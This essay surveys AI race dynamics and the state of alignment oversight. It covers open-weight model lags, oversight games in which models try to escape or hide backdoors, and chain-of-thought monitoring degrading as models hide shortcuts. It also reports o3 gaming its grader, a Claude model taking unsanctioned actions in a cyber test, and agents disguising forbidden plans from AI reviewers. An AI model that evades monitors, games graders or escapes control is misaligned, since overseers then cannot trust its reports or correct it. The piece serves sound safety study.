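If the rival copies the leader's new methods after three months, the gap stops growing at 18 points, which the leader covers in four and a half months at its new speed. The rival is then fewer months behind than before, even though the capability gap is larger.

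| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap with steady progress | Gap if the rival follows after six months | Gap if the rival copies after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 18 |

Copying holds the gap at 18 points only because the leader speeds up just once. If the leader's speed doubled again every three months and the rival copied each doubling three months later, the gap would be 18 points after three months, 30 after six and 54 after nine.

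Something milder seems to have happened in early 2026. From January to May, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At its usual rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to rise 8 points. But it was rising faster than that, and OpenAI's best score went up 6.6 points between December and April.

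### Current lags and unreleased models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so each figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

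The gap in cybersecurity is larger. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks and performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

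Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on important benchmarks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). This doesn't show that he was wrong, because none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published tested cybersecurity, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case all these estimates of China's lag are too short.

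More seriously, nobody outside a company can score a model it hasn't released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, on June 9. Someone who compared a rival with Anthropic's public models would have missed up to three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. The error is smaller if the rival also holds models back, but Chinese companies seem to spend less time on safety testing before release.

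scaling01 also distinguishes how long ago the leader passed the rival's level from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's. In the invented example, three months after the leader speeds up, the rival is six months behind by the first measure. But at its current speed it would need nine months to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3 in July, the backward-looking lag was about four to five months. Extending each company's trend, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to match Mythos Preview in late December, between eight and nine months after its limited release in April.

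Moonshot may have been quicker. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview, and was already ahead of Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. The two analyses use different indexes, so the comparison is rough. So far, followers have not fallen steadily further behind.

### What forecasts and scenarios expect after AI automates research

Extrapolating current trends gives conflicting forecasts, even before accounting for automated research. scaling01 finds that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on one popular index but never catch up on Epoch AI's index. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, while businesses adopt open models for repetitive work.

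AI-run research could break all these trends. Epoch AI expects it to matter much more within a few years and thinks it could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if their shares of computing power stayed the same. This depends on whether progress compounds, as Davidson argues, and on how quickly methods leak. Methods might leak less if AI systems discover them instead of employees who could take them to another company, but those systems would then be far more valuable to steal.

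In the *AI 2027* scenario, governments consolidate AI development. China's government gathers its best researchers into one project with much of the country's computing power. In one of two endings, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading company. That company's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, and the larger lead gives it time to replace its misaligned system with a more transparent one. In the other ending, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

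Epoch AI's estimates suggest how much computing power a real merger might bring together. The five American developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents combined, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. Training runs grow fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold increase equals about nine months of growth. The gain would come only once, and the developers use a large part of this capacity to serve customers.

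### Less pressure or a duel

A merger of that kind would help most if no foreign project were close, because the leader would then have more room to be careful. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A joint American project might roughly double the average lag, as long as China didn't respond by pooling its own resources or stealing the result.

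But China would probably respond, and two state projects would then replace nine companies. In the 2013 model, two bitter rivals can create a higher risk than five teams that care less about who wins. A commercial race among several American companies, despite having more participants, could therefore be safer than a contest between two governments that fear conquest.

Two governments would at least find it easier to negotiate and to watch each other, but their agreement would still have to cover the companies behind them. If the leaders stopped at a dangerous level of capability while nine developers were within about a year of the front, others might reach that level within a year. Followers would probably take longer, because they would have no new models to copy, but the leaders couldn't count on others staying behind.

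The best case for the early-peak claim is that one careful developer pulls far enough ahead to slow down safely. The record since GPT-4 makes a close race among a few developers look more likely, unless automated research changes the pattern. Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would give safety researchers more time, but they would also keep more rivals in the race by stopping small leads from compounding.

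## How well alignment tools keep up with the models

Limits on the speed of AI research would give safety researchers more time, but that time helps only if their tools improve faster than the models do. A tool's relative maturity is how well it works on the most capable model that developers must use it on, regardless of how much it has improved since its invention.

Suppose a monitoring system catches 70 percent of a model's attempts at sabotage. A year later, an improved version of the system would catch 90 percent of the old model's attempts but catches only 60 percent of the new model's.

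The claim that misalignment risk peaks when transformative AI arrives depends on alignment tools being immature at that point and catching up with the models afterwards. Tools that start out weak and then fall further behind would be a reason to expect a later peak.

### Measuring relative maturity

One measure is a monitor's detection rate on successive models. Researchers give each new model the same test, in which they know when it misbehaves, and record how often the monitor flags the misbehavior. They also have to count false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate.

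OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of this sort. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets, along with code for a metric called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and passes 80 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

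Such tests reveal only the weaknesses that someone has thought to look for. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet.

Another measure is the capability gap at which a weaker overseer stops catching a stronger model. This matters more as AI passes human ability, because people will then have to rely on overseers that are weaker than the systems they check, or on strong ones they have some other reason to trust.

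### How large a gap an overseer can bridge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four games between language models. In each game, a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini tries to deceive it or escape. Each model already had a chess-style rating for general ability, and its results in each game give it two more, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

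In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard reviews the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

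The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the most capable model is 400 points above the starting Guard in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 percent of the time.

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
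| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so even the best figure is close to no oversight at all.

These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to work. In one of the paper's examples, a Guard would beat an equally able Houdini 76 percent of the time but faces one 500 points more able. By the paper's formula, checking that Houdini directly works 15 percent of the time. Adding one intermediate model raises this to 18 percent, because each of the two steps works about 43 percent of the time. Adding a second lowers it to 16 percent. Nesting helps much more when the game strongly favors the Guard to begin with.

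The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. If developers upgrade the overseer along with the model, keeping the gap in general ability constant, oversight should get easier in those games.

Backdoor Code is the exception, and it is also the game most like the work AI companies now give their models. But stronger Houdinis did better there because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest Guards. The 10 percent figure is a projection from fitted lines, and it seems pessimistic given those results.

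In all four games, the researchers prompted the models to deceive, and none of the models had learned to do so through long training. Real adversaries could therefore be better or worse than the ones in these games. Earlier work on debate has a related limitation. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after debaters have been trained on the judge's verdicts, but experiments generally skip that training.

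The risk of losing control also accumulates across generations of models. If each new generation has a 10 percent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that none has escaped falls below half by the seventh generation. AI that speeds up AI research would bring that generation sooner.

Some later work aims to limit what an agent does while it is running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers one such protocol, with formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in sequence. It uses conformal methods, which set limits on future errors based on past ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a new model behaves unlike the models used for calibration, which is when developers would need it most.

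### Two ways to train for alignment

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the task it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles that still guide it when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki considers value alignment the more important problem in the long term.

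The first is to reward aligned behavior during reinforcement learning. Another AI usually scores the model's actions against a written specification or constitution. This works very well in the average case, but it depends on training that covers the right situations and on the model extending what it learned to new ones. Pachocki gives the example of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training.

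The second relies on what a model absorbs in pretraining. Developers write data that should encourage good behavior, or steer the model toward the better-behaved characters it has already learned to imitate. This can fail when they later train the same model to achieve very hard objectives, because it can learn to use its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents with another company's model.

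Developers also use harder objectives to make models more capable, so each advance puts more strain on the second method. It also exposes the first method to more situations that its training did not cover. Both methods therefore have to improve just to remain as effective as they are now, though these weaknesses don't prove that they will fall behind.

Developers can't always tell which training data are safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned.

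### Reading the model's reasoning

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will extend its training to new situations. Pachocki therefore considers checking the result arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI has mainly pursued chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another AI read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If developers reward only the outcome and not the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that the model would not face such an incentive.

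Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, kept up fairly well with the models at first. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that OpenAI's GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, this way, and that doing so was often far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), published a few months later, researchers from several leading companies recommended further work on the method but warned that it misses some misbehavior.

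By September 2026, OpenAI's evaluations indicated that it could rely on the method less and less, and Pachocki gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which exposes the reasoning to the pressure they wanted to keep away from it. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

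The last of these may be the hardest to reverse. In OpenAI's data, pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Some of that may have been catching up, but each drop still lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning.

The essay gives no figures for the decline, but Pachocki has access to OpenAI's internal tests and little reason to exaggerate a problem with his own company's main safety method. The problem was also foreseeable, since *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, November 2025) had listed four threats to the method: drift away from readable English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, indirect pressure, and a shift to reasoning that a model never puts into words.

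Even readable and honest reasoning may not reveal a problem. *Why do models task game* describes cases of models misrepresenting their work with no sign that they planned to. DeepSeek's v4 Pro, for example, used rough calculations and excuses to convince itself that it might have succeeded. A monitor looking for an intention to deceive could find none, because the model seems to have deceived itself first. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Pachocki describes.

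### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to a model's written thoughts. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any product.

Cheng quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty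 caused the change.

A monitor that depends on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them at first and more than one in three by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who tracked only what the model wrote would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Karnofsky described nearly the same situation in a 2023 story, in which a worried colleague objects that a decline in recorded incidents might only mean AIs are hiding them better.

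Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the direct cause but doesn't address the indirect pressure that Pachocki describes. Other developers have made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### Learning what the grader wants

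Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to seek high scores from the automated grader of its work instead of doing what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model with either motive behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

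The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, separated the motives by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. If a model didn't care about the grader, believing that the grader rewards finishing should not make it break its promise more often.

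They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which focused on capability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

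The late version was the more honest one when it thought honesty would score well. If the model recognized an ordinary honesty test as one, the test could therefore have shown an improvement from 24 to 9 percent even as the model came to care more about the grader than about its promise.

The pattern held more broadly but was weaker. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, by amounts that varied by task. The researchers also measured versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Their average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

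Reading the reasoning of the two versions of o3 would have caught only some of their attempts to please the grader. They reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent they acted to please it without mentioning the grader in their reasoning.

The released o3 may not have behaved this way, because OpenAI also gave it safety training. The study shows a tendency that safety training has to overcome, and that this tendency can strengthen during capability training. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow in future models, because companies are greatly expanding reinforcement learning and more capable models can more easily work out how their developers grade them. More varied training may not remove it, because a model that correctly guesses the grading criteria earns the same reward as an aligned one.

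### A low risk rating that depends on limited ability

If tools were keeping up, developers could argue that their models are safe because they are well aligned and well monitored. Anthropic's risk assessments give a rough idea of how far developers can make that argument. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al.) put the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low, though it said the evidence could still support the lower rating.

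In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic's "low" risk rating was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

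This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and prompted no changes to the conclusions.

A safety argument based on limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, and it may not hold much longer. In November, after a deeper look at data on automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its own assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

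### Newer models that behave better

However, some evidence suggests that alignment is not simply getting worse as models improve. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is the first model to benefit from some methods OpenAI had worked on for a long time. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

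Anthropic's newer models also did better in a replay of a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute. In the original test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models improved because training made them more reluctant to attack or because they more often recognized that they were in a test.

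The o3 results show why this disagreement matters. A model optimizing for a good score will behave well in any test it recognizes, so a better result could reflect better values or a more accurate prediction of what the examiner wants. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the same point about published alignment benchmarks and says researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control.

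Researchers have begun to build tests that are harder for models to recognize. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes honeypots, which give a model a realistic opportunity to do something only a misaligned model would want to do, such as tampering with the system that monitors its reasoning. Changing a model's beliefs is another attempt, since the test instructions never appear in the model's prompt. Højmark and colleagues still found models that recognized the setup and answered accordingly.

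An average can also improve while a serious weakness remains. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That weakness would especially concern a developer that hopes to use its models to improve its alignment tools.

### Immature tools and falling behind

Today's alignment tools are immature. Pachocki, whose company would gain from saying otherwise, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

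Chain-of-thought monitoring is probably falling behind the models, since all three of Pachocki's reasons get stronger as models improve or as people use them for more complicated work. Alignment training is harder to judge. The newest models behave better in tests, but the tests are getting less informative, and the study of o3 covers a single run without the safety training that would normally follow.

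The declining effectiveness of chain-of-thought monitoring counts against the claim that misalignment risk peaks when transformative AI arrives. If models reveal less in their reasoning as they become more capable, the first transformative systems will be easier to monitor this way than their successors, though the early period will still be dangerous.

Alignment tools could still keep up with the models if other tools replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki notes that past advances in alignment came from general AI progress. Human feedback became a practical way to train assistants alongside the models it improved, and chain-of-thought monitoring was not possible until reasoning models existed. The next advance in capability might also bring a new tool. He hopes to combine monitoring of written reasoning with monitors that directly access the activity inside a network, which could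 still work when a model writes nothing. The results of Engels and colleagues also allow for the possibility that overseers narrow the gap with the models they watch, provided that people can trust each new overseer.

If researchers ran the same tests on each new model, using the best monitor available at the time, rising scores would support the early-peak claim and falling scores would support the later-peak reply. Outsiders can do this for models with published weights, using the datasets that Guan and colleagues released. For the most capable closed models, outsiders would also need access to reasoning that companies normally keep hidden.

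## Human checking as the limit when AI does the research

Even if a reliable monitor finds no sign of deception in an AI's research, people still have to decide whether the experiment was sound and whether to act on the result. A company can get more AI research by running more chips, but the number of people qualified to judge that research grows slowly, and each of them has limited time.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check such output in seconds. When checking gets expensive, companies may use unchecked work, because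 it can be profitable if other people bear much of the risk and because competition pushes companies toward it.

### The checking constraint

Let *a* be the number of agent-days of work that AI does for each human workday, and let *c* be the time a person needs to check that work, as a share of the time the agents took to do it. People can check everything only if

*a* × *c* ≤ 1.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, which puts *a* at 3.1. If checking takes 30 percent of the time the work took, checking 3.1 agent-days of work fills 93 percent of a reviewer's day. At ten agent-days, the reviewer can keep up only if checking takes no more than 10 percent of the time the work took.

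| Agent-days per human day | Most time checking can take, if people only check | Most time checking can take, if people check for half the day | Share of work people can check if checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 32% | 16% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 3.3% |

Researchers who spent all their time checking AI work would have none left to choose problems or decide which results to pursue. People still make those decisions at OpenAI, where high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write.

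The ratio *a* is also rising fast. Before June, the agents' total running time was below total human labor time, so *a* more than tripled in under three months. Another tripling would bring it to nearly ten. Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart of agent costs, notes that the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000 a day. If running time is roughly proportional to spending, they already have over ten times as much agent work to check as the median researcher.

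Running time is a crude measure of work, though. An agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment, or it may take ten minutes to write a program that a person needs an hour to review, in which case *c* is 6. The 30 percent is only an assumption, and the true share must vary widely between tasks.

OpenAI's data on interventions give some idea of how much human attention agents still need. Over roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Steering an agent is different from checking its results, but both take up people's time. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, so the measurement itself depends on AI evaluation of agents' work.

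OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If checking and deciding make up a fifth of a project's labor, agents that did everything else instantly could make it at most five times as fast.

The limit on how much work people can check holds back AI research only if the company insists on checking, because it could also use unchecked work. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Kahn takes this to mean that companies will slow down or governments will make them. The model by Catalini and colleagues suggests a worse possibility, that companies will continue at full speed and check less.

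### Work that software can check

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Several mathematicians examined it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took another year to repair. In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

The agents' proof is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every logical step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to get through it, but nobody had to read it. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to work on next. Lean checked the steps, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. People had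 to trust only the software and a short statement that stays the same length however long the proof gets, so *c* is close to zero for this kind of work.

Software testing is less conclusive than proof but still saves a lot of human time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote 100,000 lines for $20,000 without active human intervention, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. This is good evidence that the compiler works, although it may contain errors that Linux doesn't trigger.

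There is no automatic check for whether an alignment method will still work on a stronger model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research involves many of these. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and then judge how much the result reveals about how it would act if it had that chance.

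People checking AI research also have to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe, but if they all depend on the same theory of how models work, an error in that theory could make them all wrong. A reviewer could find no mistakes in any of the papers and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

### Alignment research with a score

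Some alignment research can be scored without a person reading every result, and AI already does this kind of work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude agents searched for training methods that would reduce known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and public benchmarks measured the result. For the same study, 28 experienced safety researchers were each asked to spend up to eight hours developing an idea.

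The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures in the study. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Still, their methods worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

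In an early test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. One AI helped align a more capable one here, as people hope will happen, but the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and the score covered only ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

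People may be able to turn more of alignment research into tasks that can be scored. They would then build good benchmarks, and agents would test hundreds of methods on them. Chen and colleagues recommend roughly this division of labor. People would still have to answer the fuzzy question of whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, and the approach doesn't help with failures nobody has thought of yet.

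### What happened to code review

Programming provides the best evidence so far of what people do when AI produces work faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Developers there submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them into the program. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests slightly more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

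The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Because the total had tripled, these figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number with no human comment roughly quadrupled.

AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as their coverage rose from 19 to 84 percent. Code quality at the company didn't obviously fall. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain.

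Open-source projects show a similar shift. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-written pull requests in a large collection from GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. But people may be catching up, since the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell steadily from about May 2025 in the projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

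Errors in code are relatively easy to catch, because many show up when somebody runs the program. An error in a study of whether a model is trustworthy might not show up until people had already trusted the model. If reviewers let their standards slip on alignment research as they did on code, they would get much less warning of mistakes.

### AI reviewers and shared flaws

The obvious remedy is to have AI check AI's work. Anthropic did this after its engineers' code output tripled in a year and review became a bottleneck. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of a commercial version of the tool, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent once teams of agents reviewed nearly all of them. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the agents' findings as incorrect, but a person still has to approve each change.

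Results were less impressive across 300 open-source projects, where *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6 percent of the changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those suggested by people. Both findings concern the comments that AI reviewers made. The errors they missed matter more for safety, and engineers can't mark an error that neither they nor the AI noticed.

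Adding more AI reviewers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss one error in a thousand. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model, and half the errors each one misses are missed by every copy, three reviewers still miss about 5 percent, and a hundred would miss about the same share.

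Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect such shared blind spots. Copies of a model share weights and training data, and developers have trained them to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people overlook too. Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. In one hypothetical example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that the researchers are looking for scheming.

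In the study by Chen and colleagues, which used this kind of review, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods and another copy of it had to approve the code. A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would accept it. None of those eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. This is fairly reassuring, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the scan also used Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm each case, so the total leaves out any cheating that the model can't recognize.

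A company could use another developer's models as reviewers, although models trained on similar text and rewarded for similar things will still share some flaws. It could also measure how often its reviewers miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would give a miss rate for the kinds of errors the first team thought to hide.

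### Sampling, proof and slower release

People could also check only a sample of the work. If agents do ten days of work per human day, and checking takes 30 percent as long as the work itself, people can check a third of it. A random third is enough to find common errors. If 1 percent of outputs have a certain flaw, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one output in 10,000 has it, the chance is about 1 percent, and one sabotaged experiment might be enough to get a dangerous model approved.

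Human reviewers who can check only a sample of an AI's work can get more from their effort by choosing the sample carefully. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that uses simple features, such as the size of a change and the types of file involved, to predict which agent-written changes will take the most effort to review. If reviewers had time for only 20 percent of the changes and used the model to choose them, they would catch 69 percent of the high-effort ones. However, a change can be dangerous without being difficult to review. Anthropic reports that its AI reviewers caught a one-line edit that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service.

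Developers already choose what to review by how risky it looks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. This ranking makes sense for preventing immediate product failures, but automatic checking relies on tests, so a bad test can hide later errors. Asking an AI to pick out the most important research papers has a similar weakness, because people then have to trust its judgment of importance.

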